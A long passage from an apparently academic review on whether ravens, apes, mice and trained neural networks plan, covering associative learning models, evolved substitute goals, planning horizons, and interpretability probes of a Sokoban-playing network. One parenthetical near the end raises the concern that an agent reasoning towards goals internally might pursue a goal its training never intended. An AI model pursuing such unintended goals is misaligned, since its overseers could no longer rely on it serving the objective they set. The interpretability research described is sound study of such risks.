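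The ravens chose the useful object far more often than expected by chance, and almost every time in the last two tests. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan flexibly. Great apes seemed to do the same in a similar 2006 experiment, in which bonobos and orangutans kept tools for up to 14 hours.

### How stored values can look like foresight

Lind simulated both experiments with a learner that never considers the future. It stores a value v for each behaviour towards each stimulus, and a value w for the stimulus itself. When a behaviour leads to a new stimulus, both values change by a delta rule:

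v_new = v + α · (u′ + w′ − v)

w_new = w + α · (u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the new stimulus, such as the value of food, and w′ is the value the learner has learned to attach to it. The learning rate α is 0.2. The learner chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to e^v, so it usually chooses the one with the highest v but sometimes explores others.

Suppose the food is worth 6, as in Lind's simulations, and every behaviour starts with a value of 1. The learner behaves at random at first, and eventually it gives a bottle cap to the person and gets food. The value of facing the person rises from 0 to 1.2. The next time the learner picks up a cap and finds itself facing the person, the value of picking up caps starts to rise too, because facing the person now has value. With more training, the value of the food spreads back to the cap. Psychologists call this *conditioned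 reinforcement*, and animal trainers rely on it when they teach an animal to work for the sound of a clicker.

The following table applies these equations to the ravens' training, assuming that every trial succeeded and omitting the small penalty that Lind attached to each behaviour. The value of taking a distractor falls to 0.33 after five unrewarded experiences.

| Rewarded training trials | Value of taking the object | Chance of choosing it over three distractors | Chance with a small reward worth 2 also on offer |
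|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (stone) | 3.15 | 85% | 67% |
| 35 (cap) | 5.98 | 99% | 97% |

The learner therefore prefers the cap at the first test, before it has ever had to save one. It also passes up the small reward because the cap has the higher stored value, and this looks like self-control. A wait of 17 hours makes little difference, since these values are long-term memories. The ravens also kept earning food with the objects they chose, so the tests trained them further. This helps explain why they did almost perfectly after the longest wait, which came late in the experiment.

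Conditioned reinforcement is essential to the result. When Lind removed its term, w, leaving a version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the objects lost their value because food never came immediately after picking one up. The learner then increasingly took the small reward.

With the same learning settings for apes and ravens, the full model reproduced the ravens' higher success, which Lind attributes to their longer training and their experience with the distractors. But the simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones did, and their performance with caps fell less in the second test. Lind also had to guess what the animals knew beforehand. The simulations show that stored values could explain most of the data, but not that ravens lack foresight. Lind claims only that we can't rule out the simpler explanation, and he says his model doesn't yet cover the experiments on food-hiding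 birds.

### Replies and remaining disagreements

Part of the dispute is about what counts as planning. In *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018), a reply to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where it has no inherited predisposition. Lind points out that his learner meets this definition. But the learner has no world model, so it doesn't plan in the sense of working out consequences when it decides. It stores a value for a bottle cap without recording why the cap is valuable.

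Robert Hampton argues that the raven study "does not demonstrate planning in ravens" and calls for experiments that explicitly test other explanations. Some ape researchers accept the same difficulty. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans could choose an object and exchange it for food after a considerable delay, but concedes that the apes may have chosen it only because of heavy reinforcement.

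The 2006 ape experiment included a test meant to rule out conditioning. Apes found food if they brought the right tool back, but they didn't have to use it. They did worse than apes that used the tool, which the experimenters took as evidence of planning. Lind replies that the connection between tool and food was less clear in this test, so conditioning would be slower too. The two new apes brought back a correct tool only 2 times out of 16, so the result doesn't do much to decide between planning and conditioning.

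### Changing the goal or the layout

In the Northwestern Engineering article, MacIver's example of a habit is typing an old password for a while after changing it. Stored values are also slow to update after a change, which suggests a better test for ravens.

Suppose a raven has been trained until stones and caps both have a value of 6. The experimenter then puts the raven, with a cap already in its beak, in front of the person, who refuses the cap ten times. In Lind's model, the value of facing the person falls to 0.64, but the value of picking up a cap is still 6, because the raven hasn't picked one up since. When offered a stone and a cap, the learner takes the cap half the time. After it chooses the cap and meets the person again, the cap's value falls to 4.93 and the chance of choosing it falls to about a quarter. A planner would take the stone on the first trial. Lind recommends testing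 animals without rewards, as researchers do in studies of this kind, so that they can't learn the answer during the test.

Changing the goal doesn't always show whether an animal is planning. The animal could store the distance between every two places in its territory and reach a new goal by always moving closer to it. A new wall would make those distances wrong. If the animal saw the wall and immediately took the best detour, without having walked it before, that would be stronger evidence of planning. The detour would still have to be better than the one the animal would take by following a simple rule, such as keeping to the wall.

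*Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* describes a similar experiment. Mice explored a raised arena for about ten minutes before a frightening sound or image made them run for shelter. They took one of two side paths in 82% of 61 escapes when the direct path was a dead end, and took the direct path in 60% of 47 escapes when it was open. They had learned the layout without first failing to escape, but they could have learned during exploration that the direct path was a poor one, and stored that.

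Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) make such shortcuts harder in their preprint, *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*. Their mice run to a visible signal in a complex maze, with a new random start and goal on every trial. A fixed sequence of turns fails when the start changes, and heading straight for the goal fails when a wall is in the way. The design can therefore distinguish both strategies from using the maze's structure to choose a route. It is less suited to distinguishing a route worked out on the spot from one based on stored distances, unless the maze itself changes.

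New Caledonian crows provide the best recent evidence about planning with tools. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, showed crows a baited apparatus, let them choose among five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They conclude that the crows planned for a specific future event. If the right tool depends on which apparatus the crow has seen, the crow must remember the apparatus and can't rely on a single stored value for each tool. But it could still have learned a separate value for each combination of tool and apparatus. The crows had practised the sequence of events, so the test is most informative for combinations that had never earned them food in that sequence.

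*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* summarises another experiment with this species, in which crows had to use one tool to get a second, which they needed to reach food. They completed sequences of up to three steps, although each part was out of sight of the others. Lind's learner can also chain behaviours, but only after experience has carried the value of the food back through each link. A crow that put familiar steps together in a new order on its first attempt would be doing something the learner cannot.

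Mugan and MacIver cite brain recordings by Adam Johnson and David Redish from rats that paused at a junction in a maze. While a rat stood still, neurons that normally indicate its location fired as if it were moving ahead along the possible paths. This looks much more like simulating alternatives than looking up a stored value, although the recordings alone don't show that the rat used this activity to choose.

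## Goals selected for agents that cannot look far ahead

Even if Johnson and Redish's rats were simulating the paths in front of them, they were planning for food a few metres away, whereas selection acts on how many descendants a rat leaves. Rats and people want food for its own sake. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) explains why selection might favour this, even though it might seem simpler for an animal to want descendants and treat food as a means to them.

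### A taste that makes up for a bad estimate

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent has one chance to eat, and success means surviving long enough to reproduce. It succeeds with probability p if it eats and q if it refuses. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next, and the agent has to estimate them from noisy signals. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and the act of eating is worth y, whatever follows. The agent therefore eats when

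y + (estimate of p) > (estimate of q).

An agent with y = 0 cares only about reproducing. If its estimates are the best possible given its signals, selection favours y = 0, because a taste for food could only make its choices worse. But Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the agent must interpret every signal by the same rule, however reliable the signal is, so some taste for or against eating nearly always helps. With the best y, the agent is undecided exactly when eating makes no difference on average.

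In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent perceives it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal of q is noise, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the agent treats it as accurate. When the two estimates are equal, p averages 1/2, which is more than q, so the agent should eat. The best taste is y = 1/3. By my arithmetic, this one inherited number raises the agent's chance of success from 50% to 52.5%, almost half of the way to the 55.6% that an agent would reach by interpreting its signals perfectly.

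The taste has the same effect on behaviour as a mistaken belief that eating is safer by 1/3, so an observer who saw only the agent's choices could not tell which of the two it had. Price and Jones put their correction for risk into the probabilities, and Samuelson and Swinkels put theirs into the utilities.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection shapes tastes instead of simply improving beliefs because it can search only so much. Liking carrots a little more takes only a small mutation, and each step towards the best taste raises fitness. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take a vast number of coordinated changes. An animal also cannot learn from its own life that famine may follow generations of plenty. The argument is plausible for nutrition, but it assumes a single rule for all signals, which they concede is unrealistic if taken literally. The more finely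 selection can fit beliefs to situations, the less it needs to rely on tastes.

The best taste also depends on the setting, because an agent's errors vary with the setting. Samuelson and Swinkels compare food that the agent would have to hunt with food in front of it. They assume that the agent judges the dangers of a hunt more accurately than the risk of going without a meal. In a numerical example, selection favours a push of 1/8 towards hunting and 3/8 towards eating food that is already there. An agent can have both pushes if it values eating at 1/8 and leaving visible food uneaten at −1/4. Such an agent might avoid seeing food that it intends to refuse. Its values depend on what else is on offer, which must also be true of an animal that violates regularity.

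This agent makes a single decision, so the model says nothing about how far ahead an agent should plan.

### A bird that looks a few steps ahead

Computer scientists have asked a similar question about *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Designers usually make the reward equal to whatever they want the agent to achieve. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues instead separate reward from fitness. They define the best reward as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness by the end of the agent's life, and they search for it by simulating many lives.

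Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used this method on an agent with a limited planning horizon. The agent is a bird on a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows, so each is a dead-end corridor that opens on the left. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. The bird can move in four directions or eat. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the right end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms eaten.

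The bird sees its own position, the worm's position and whether it is hungry. It learns a world model by counting how often each action led to each result, and then chooses by looking d steps ahead:

Q_d(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R + 0.99 · max Q_{d−1}(s′, a′)], with Q₀ = 0.

Here P is the learned probability that action a in state s leads to s′, R is the reward, and the maximum is over the next action a′. If several actions have the same value, the bird picks among them at random.

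Suppose the bird is at the end of the top corridor and the worm is at the end of the bottom one. The bird needs six moves and a bite, and the reward arrives one step later, so it has to look eight steps ahead to find any reward. With a horizon of four, every action looks worthless and the bird wanders. It then takes 15 steps on average to get back to the open end of the corridor, which is only two steps away.

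Sorg and colleagues searched rewards of the form

R = β₁ · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action after one step adds nothing, after two steps it adds 0.5·β₂, and after ten steps 0.9·β₂. The true objective is β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0. With a positive β₂, the bird also likes doing what it has not done lately. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes nothing, so the search only had to find their signs and their ratio. Sorg and colleagues ran it separately for each horizon from 0 to 9, scored candidates over 10,000 steps, and then compared the best one with the true objective over 200,000.

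At a horizon of 0, the reward made no difference because the bird never used it. At horizons of 8 and above, the true objective produced the best possible behaviour. At horizons in between, a bird with the substitute reward did better than one with the true objective. At some of these horizons, it ate at least as many worms as a bird with the true objective that looked two steps further ahead.

### Unlimited planning with a faulty model

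In further experiments, Sorg and colleagues removed the limit on planning and gave the bird a faulty world model instead. In the first, the bird couldn't see the worm until it reached the worm's location, and its model was built as if the current view contained everything relevant. So after eating a worm, the bird expected to find food in the same place, where the next worm never appears. Singh and colleagues report that over lives of 10,000 steps, a bird with the true objective ate 1.1 worms on average, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5 and a bird with the best substitute objective ate 408.7. The substitute's weights were 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty.

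In the second experiment, the middle of the grid was a dark room of two cells that the bird could not tell apart. With the true objective, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting sometimes to come out on the other. In the third, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, and its model did not include the connection between the worm's position and the wind. In both experiments, the substitute objective included a penalty for places where the model had recently predicted badly, so the bird learned to take the longer route.

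| Fault in the model | Random moves | True objective | Best substitute | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm out of sight | 60 | 0.1 | 745 | 1,153 |
| Dark room | 44 | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| Fan | 18 | 335 | 806 | 826 |

The figures are worms per 10,000 steps, averaged over runs of 200,000. The comparison agent in the first row keeps a belief state about where the worm could be, and in the other two it always avoids the places that the bird models badly. (The hidden-worm substitute scores higher here than in Singh and colleagues' shorter lives, perhaps because early learning takes up less of a long one.)

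These birds could plan as far ahead as needed, but they still did badly with the true objective. The substitute objective made up most of the difference, though the belief state did better by more than half when the worm was hidden. Selection could favour either one, depending on how much the belief state's extra memory reduces fitness, which Sorg and colleagues don't estimate.

The researchers also chose to reward novelty and penalise bad predictions before the search could weigh the two. A natural lineage would need to evolve a way of sensing each. The reward tuned for the fan scored as well in the dark room as the one tuned there, which suggests that the weights, at least, need not be exact.

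Substitute rewards can also help an agent that doesn't plan. Singh and colleagues simulated an agent that learned stored values, much like Lind's learner, in a world where the only food was inside closed boxes. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a slightly smaller penalty for a half-open box than for the usual hungry state. The agent therefore practiced opening boxes while they were empty and already knew the way to them when food arrived.

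A smaller finding from the same experiment makes it harder to infer an agent's goals. Among rewards that depended only on eating, those with a small penalty for every hungry step did better than those without. Shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't change which policy is ideal, so in theory the two kinds of agent have the same goal. But the penalty made untried actions look good by comparison, so the agent explored more.

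### Short horizons and scarce data

The birds with faulty models could not have corrected them by collecting more data. A planner with the right kind of model but little experience does lack data, and a shorter horizon can help it even if its goal stays the same. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this as *overfitting*, in which a method fits chance features of a small sample.

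An invented example shows the trade-off. A bird can eat a berry worth 1 now, or fly to a valley where it finds nothing at first but on some days later finds a meal worth 4. In nine valleys out of ten, the meal is there 10% of the time, so the trip is worth 0.4 on average. In the tenth, it is there 50% of the time, so the trip is worth 2 on average. The table shows how much each planner loses on average compared with a bird that knows how often its valley has the meal.

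| Planner | Loss, poor valley | Loss, rich valley | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| Two steps, trusting the average of 2 visits | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.128 |
| Two steps, trusting the average of 50 visits | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Two steps, Bayes' rule after 2 visits | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.080 |

The one-step planner always takes the berry. This is a *bias*, an error that more data would not remove. The two-step planner doesn't have this bias, but after only two visits, a single lucky meal can make it mistake a poor valley for a rich one. With 50 visits it almost never makes this mistake. The planner in the last row knows how common rich valleys are and applies Bayes' rule, and it beats the one-step planner using the same two visits. So a short horizon helps a planner that treats its estimates as the truth, but a planner that handled its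 uncertainty properly would not need one here.

Jiang and colleagues' planners do take their estimates as the truth. Each multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, which gives it a horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps. The score uses a fixed γ₀ of, say, 0.99, or about 100 steps, but the planner may use a smaller γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1−δ the planner's loss is at most

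(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + 2/(1 − γ)² · √(log(2·S·A·Π/δ) / (2n)).

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and n the number of times the planner has tried each action in each state. The first term is the bias, which disappears when γ reaches γ₀. The second term is the overfitting, which shrinks with more data and grows with the horizon, partly because a longer horizon increases Π, the number of policies that could be optimal for some world with the given rewards. At γ = 0, the only such policy is to take the largest immediate reward (if there are no ties). As γ approaches 1, the number rises to at least A^(S−2). With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Having more candidate policies makes it more likely that a bad one looks best by chance.

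The formula is a guide to the shape of the trade-off but not its size. With ten states, two actions and 20 tries of each, the bound on the loss for a ten-step horizon is above 170 at 95% confidence, even though no policy can lose more than 100.

The simulations are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated random problems with ten states and two actions, set γ₀ to 0.99, and let the planner try each action 2, 5, 10 or 20 times in each state. As the horizon grew, the plans always scored better in the learned model, but in the real problem they improved and then got worse. With more data, the decline began at a longer horizon. The planner had no limit on its computation, so the need to save computation does not explain why shorter horizons did better.

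Whether a planning horizon is too short depends on the agent's world. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari study planners with accurate models and relate the loss from a short horizon to the structure of the rewards and transitions between states. The best horizon can also vary between states in the same world. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the horizon for each state according to how much error the model accumulates around it, and reports much more efficient learning than the comparison methods achieved.

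### One step ahead and three steps ahead

Looking further ahead can also be a disadvantage when others react to it. In *Three steps ahead*, Heller (2015) studies a population that plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each round, both players earn 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 6 and the other player gets 0. The number of rounds is random, and a player with a foresight of k finds out when the game will end once k rounds remain. Each player also has some chance, say 50%, of recognising the opponent's foresight.

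Heller finds a stable population in which some players look one step ahead and the rest look three. While the end is unknown, everyone cooperates unless the two players acted differently in the previous round. One-step players defect only in the last round. Three-step players defect in the last two rounds, and in the round before those if they recognise that the opponent is not a one-step player. With these payoffs, the population is in balance when half the players are of each kind. The table shows earnings over the last three rounds for both kinds and for a newcomer that looks two steps ahead.

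| Foresight | Against a one-step player | Against a three-step player | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 11 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Two steps | 12 | 4.5 | 8.25 |
| Three steps | 12 | 5 | 8.5 |

A one-step player loses a point by not defecting earlier. But when a three-step opponent recognises a one-step player, the opponent cooperates for one more round, because the one-step player will still be cooperating in the round after. The opponent does not cooperate for this extra round with the two-step newcomer, which reacts too late to protect itself.

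A four-step player can at best copy the three-step players and earn the same. If it uses its extra step to defect a round earlier against a three-step player, it gains 1 point and loses 2.5 on average, because the opponent retaliates in a round when it would otherwise have cooperated half the time. It loses more against a one-step player. Extra foresight is useless here even when it carries no penalty. Heller proves that the mixture also resists newcomers if players occasionally make mistakes.

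The result holds only if the chance of recognition is intermediate, between about 0.31 and 0.8 with these payoffs. If recognition is too rare, short foresight earns too little extra cooperation. If it is too reliable, players defect earlier and earlier. Heller proves that the mixture is the only stable outcome if cooperation pays more than three times as much as mutual defection and players start out cooperating. Without the requirement that players start out cooperating, there is a stable population for any number of steps in which everyone looks that far ahead. The model also treats foresight as information about when the game ends and gives players perfect memories, so it leaves out the difficulty of planning. Short foresight helps in this model because other players can recognize it, so the same benefit wouldn't apply to a bee foraging among flowers.

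### When a long horizon would win

In each of these models, a short horizon or a substitute goal wins because of a particular limit, and relaxing that limit reverses the result or removes the advantage. Selection could therefore still produce long-term planners where these limits are weaker. The bird needs to look only eight steps ahead, and the extra steps may be worth having in patchy cover, where Mugan and MacIver's planning prey did best. An animal that lives long or learns from its elders can also accumulate more data, which moves Jiang and colleagues' trade-off towards longer horizons.

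An agent with a substitute goal can still plan. The birds with faulty models planned without limit for a mixture of worms and novelty. An animal could inherit a taste for food and make elaborate plans to get it without considering its descendants.

Substitute goals also go wrong when the world changes faster than selection can adjust them. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the urge to put on fat before winter, which is a poor guide for people with a reliable food supply. A planner whose goal was to leave descendants could stop putting on fat once it learned that famine was unlikely. But it would need good evidence, and it would be relying on the kind of belief that Samuelson and Swinkels expect to be unreliable.

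None of these models lets goals, beliefs and horizon evolve together, and the order in which they evolve could matter. A bird with a horizon of four and a taste for novelty already scores closer to the best possible than one that wants only worms, so it has less to gain from looking eight steps ahead. A lineage that evolves early a good substitute for long-range planning might never face much selection pressure to plan further ahead.

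## Artificial networks selected on tasks that reward planning

Experimenters can give artificial agents a task that seems to require foresight, select for performance, and then examine the best performer's internal workings to see whether it plans. Most evidence of this kind comes from gradient training, which, like evolution, favours whatever scores well. Gradient training estimates, for each connection in one network, whether strengthening it slightly would raise the score, and then adjusts all the connections at once. It can tune a million connections this way, which is far harder to do by random mutation.

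If a trained network plans, then a network of that size can implement planning, and selection for performance can favour planning without rewarding it directly. Both points also apply to evolution, but only agents that evolved are good evidence about how long mutation and selection would take to produce a planner.

### Evolved agents that build bridges

In *Neuroevolution of Agents Capable of Reactive and Deliberative Behaviours in Novel and Dynamic Environments*, Robinson, Ellis and Channon (2007) put agents on a 20 by 20 grid with a river across it and a resource on the far side. To cross, an agent has to build a bridge by carrying stones to the water one at a time. It dies if it drowns or steps on a trap. An agent scores only if it reaches the resource, so it gets no reward for placing the first stone.

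Each agent has two networks. The designers fixed the navigation network, which has one neuron for every square of the grid. Jolley and Channon, in *Evolving Robust, Deliberate Motion Planning With a Shallow Convolutional Neural Network*, give a simple version of its rule for the activity x of square i:

xᵢ ← min(⅛ · Σⱼ max(xⱼ, 0) + Iᵢ, 15).

The sum covers the neighbouring squares. Iᵢ is 15 if the object on the square attracts the agent, −15 if the object repels the agent, and 0 otherwise. After fifty repetitions, activity slopes down from the attractive squares and around the obstacles, and the agent steps to the neighbouring square with the highest activity.

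Evolution sets the weights of a small decision network. Its inputs are the object on the agent's square and whether the agent is carrying a stone. Its outputs determine whether stones, water, traps and the resource each attract the agent, repel it or do neither, and whether the agent picks something up or puts it down.

In the evolved strategy, an empty-handed agent on grass goes to the nearest stone and avoids the water. Once it has a stone, it ignores the water and heads for the resource, so it walks into the river, drops the stone there and goes back for another. When the bridge is complete, activity from the resource spreads across it and the agent follows. The decision network has no memory and doesn't count stones. It switches between a few sets of likes and dislikes, and the half-built bridge records how far the agent has got. Evolution produced these agents' substitute goals, like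 the birds' taste for novelty, but not their planner.

Robinson and colleagues also moved a wall of traps in front of a half-built bridge, and the agent at once started building in another direction. An immediate detour like this would be good evidence of planning in a raven, but here the designers wrote the part of the agent that plans its route.

Even with that help, every agent scored zero when the only map had a river two squares wide, so the search was random. Robinson and colleagues had to add a map with a finished bridge and another with a river one square wide. In 15 simulations, it took 5,700 three-agent tournaments on average before 80% of the agents tested could cross the finished bridge. The two-square river took about 99,000 on average, with a range of 13,000 to 437,750. There was little sign of gradual progress in between. The population kept solving the easy map until an agent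 that could build appeared by chance.

Jolley and Channon then let evolution set part of the navigation network too. They replaced its fixed rule with a filter of nine weights, applied to every square and its eight neighbours. They ran each version 100 times, for up to 10,000 generations, and tested the successful agents in 10,000 new worlds with a river three squares wide.

| What evolved | Number of weights | Successful runs | Mean generations needed | New worlds completed |
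|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision network | 44 | 100% | 44 | 99.96% |
| Navigation filter, with a working decision network supplied | 9 | 100% | 846 | 98.97% |
| Both together | 53 | 44% | 674 | 96.72% |

Evolving an agent's likes and dislikes together with its navigation failed more than half the time, because the agent scores nothing unless both are good. The digital brains that had to assemble a counter from several gates faced the same difficulty.

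So evolution can tune a route planner. Among agents that completed at least 98% of the new worlds, those with both parts evolved finished slightly faster than those with the designers' rule. But Jolley and Channon had already supplied the planner's form: the map with one neuron per square, the use of the same nine weights everywhere, the fifty repetitions and the rule of stepping towards the highest activity.

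### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues relied more on training. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. It can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. Like the evolved filter, it applies the same small patterns of connections at every square. It runs through its layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move. Its training is *model-free*, meaning that the network is given no simulator and isn't trained to predict the next board. Training makes moves more likely when they lead to better results than expected.

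After a billion steps of training, this agent solved 99% of new levels. An agent with a built-in simulator of the future, which Guez and colleagues trained for comparison, solved 84%. The first agent had not just memorised levels, because its performance dropped by only 3.5% when it was trained on four boxes and tested on seven.

When Guez and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The board didn't change during the wait, so the improvement came from extra computation. An ordinary recurrent network, which has no internal map of the board, gained nothing from waiting.

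The benefit from a pause suggests planning but doesn't prove it. A network with a stored policy could also benefit if its internal state took a few steps to settle at the start of a level. Guez and colleagues acknowledged this and deliberately defined planning by behaviour. Stronger evidence required finding a plan in the network's internal state.

### Finding the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained *linear probes* to predict which way the agent would next push a box off each square and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. The probes made these predictions from weighted sums of the network's 32 numbers at that square. A probe this simple can't solve Sokoban by itself, and probes given only the board did far worse. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, joined up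 into routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate while the agent stood still, as one would expect if it were still forming a plan.

A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route itself in 90–99% of cases and pushed a box along it in 56–81%. With random patterns of similar size, the figures were 28–34% and 4–32%.

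The random patterns succeeded more often than is ideal for a control, because a disturbed agent sometimes takes the long route anyway. The levels were also simple and made for the experiment. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network, with 1.29 million parameters, and tested it on levels that a greedy player can't solve. Their probe for box movements predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

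Changing a box's direction in the plan changed the actual push 49% of the time on average. The agent often did not make the new push when it would trap the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when Taufeeque and colleagues counted a success if any of the three other directions worked without an obvious trap. Changing the agent's own direction had much less effect, at 7% on average and 21% by the more generous count. The plan seems to consist mainly of box movements, from which the agent works out its own steps.

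I find the cases where the network did not follow the stored arrows more informative than the cases where it did. If it just followed stored arrows, it should follow bad ones as readily as good ones. It also usually returned to a better plan once the interference stopped.

The network also learned to use extra steps for planning. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a penalty. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, making the network wait six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of these early circles. When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the network made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Its plan also improved faster during circles than at other times.

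The agent loses 0.1 points per step and earns 10 for finishing the level, so walking a six-step circle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by at least about six percentage points. Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey lost nothing by planning, because the predator waited while they did it. This agent lost points for the steps it took to get extra computation, and training still favoured taking them when its plan was poor.

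### How the network extends a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the mechanism from the network's connections. The network has 96 channels, each a map of the board with one number per square. The paper identifies 59 of them as *path channels*, which hold planned movements. If a box needs two pushes down and then two to the right, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of its route and a "right" channel on the next two.

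The network builds such a route roughly as follows:

1. Connections from the board image activate a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Other connections extend each piece of route by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Going straight has larger weights than turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. This spreads back along a blocked route and erases its last few steps, which lets another route grow.
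4. Where routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The connections in step 2 encode where a box ends up after a push, so they are part of a world model. The network developed this model without being trained to make predictions.

To test the classification, Taufeeque and colleagues cleared the memory of the path channels at every step, so that the network had to rebuild their contents from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Changing the box channels altered the agent's move in 86% of cases, a slightly higher rate than with the earlier probes. In a less detailed analysis, the researchers found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more networks that they had trained separately.

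The memory test also helps explain how a small network can plan 50 steps ahead. The network has only nine layers' worth of computation before each move, which isn't much for a long puzzle. But it keeps its plan from one move to the next, repairing and extending it as it acts, whereas Mugan and MacIver's prey starts again each time.

Whether this is *search* depends on what one requires. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 definition of search is to generate several plans, predict how good each would be and pick the best. They found no sign of a value for each plan, and the time the network needed for a level didn't correlate with how many positions a standard search program had to examine. They hold this negative conclusion with low confidence, because the network could be searching in a way their tests missed. (They care about the difference partly because an agent that reasons towards goals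 internally might pursue a goal its training never intended.)

I think the network plans by the definition used so far, because it works out where pushes lead when it has to decide and drops routes that fail. But it isn't a general planner. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted it to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved them on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however long it had to compute. In 2025, they multiplied the strength of its route-extending connections by 1.4, and it solved a 40 by 40 level. That suggests the limit comes partly from activity fading along a long route, a problem that a program with an explicit list of moves wouldn't have.

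Explicit search can still solve more levels than a trained network if it has enough time. On the hardest levels, Guez and colleagues' best network solved 80% in under 48 minutes of computing. A tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94%, but took 10 hours. For an animal or a robot that has to move soon, the network would often be the better choice.

The network's planning may also depend partly on its architecture, not only on training. A Sokoban board is a grid on which a push affects only nearby squares, and the network has a matching grid inside it. The same connections apply everywhere on this internal grid, so the network needs to learn only once how to extend a route. A recurrent network of the same depth without the internal grid solved only 74% of levels. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but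 they say it's still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### World models that are only good enough

The Sokoban network's world model covers little more than its routes require. Daniel Freeman, Luke Metz and David Ha described a similar effect in their 2019 paper *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*. On many steps, they replaced an agent's real observation with the output of a second network. Training rewarded performance on the task, not the accuracy of that output. The second network still became a predictive model that served the task, but it was inaccurate elsewhere because selection does not correct errors that never affect the score.

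Other agents learn a world model because their designers train them to predict. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared one such agent, DreamerV2, with two model-free ones. The agents collect food from two patches. The n-th step in a patch yields 30 · e^(−0.01n), so the food runs down the longer an agent stays. If the patches are x steps apart, the average intake from staying n steps is

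E(n) = (r(1) + … + r(n)) / (x + n),

where r(i) is the yield of step i. An agent should leave when the next step would yield less than this average. Ecologists know the rule as the *marginal value theorem*. With patches three steps apart, the formula gives a best stay of 24 steps, and with patches nine steps apart it gives 40.

DreamerV2 stayed in patches for close to the predicted time in at least three of the four layouts, and it tended to stay slightly too long, as many animals do. The model-free agent PPO was much further off. It wandered between patches and stayed longest on average in the layout where it should have left soonest. The other model-free agent, R2D2, never learned the task.

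I don't think the experiment by Fonseca and colleagues can support their conclusion that the ability to anticipate drives efficient foraging. They trained each agent only three times, didn't tune any of them, and tested them on the same layouts used in training. The agents also differ in much more than whether they have a world model. DreamerV2 can train on imagined experience, so it may just have learned faster from the same 1.5 million steps.

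The task also doesn't need much foresight. An agent that always left after 31 steps, when a patch was about 27% poorer than at the start, would be within 1% of the best possible intake in all four layouts. Because the patch gets darker as its food runs out, a single threshold is enough to tell the agent when to leave, and evolution finds that sort of rule easily.

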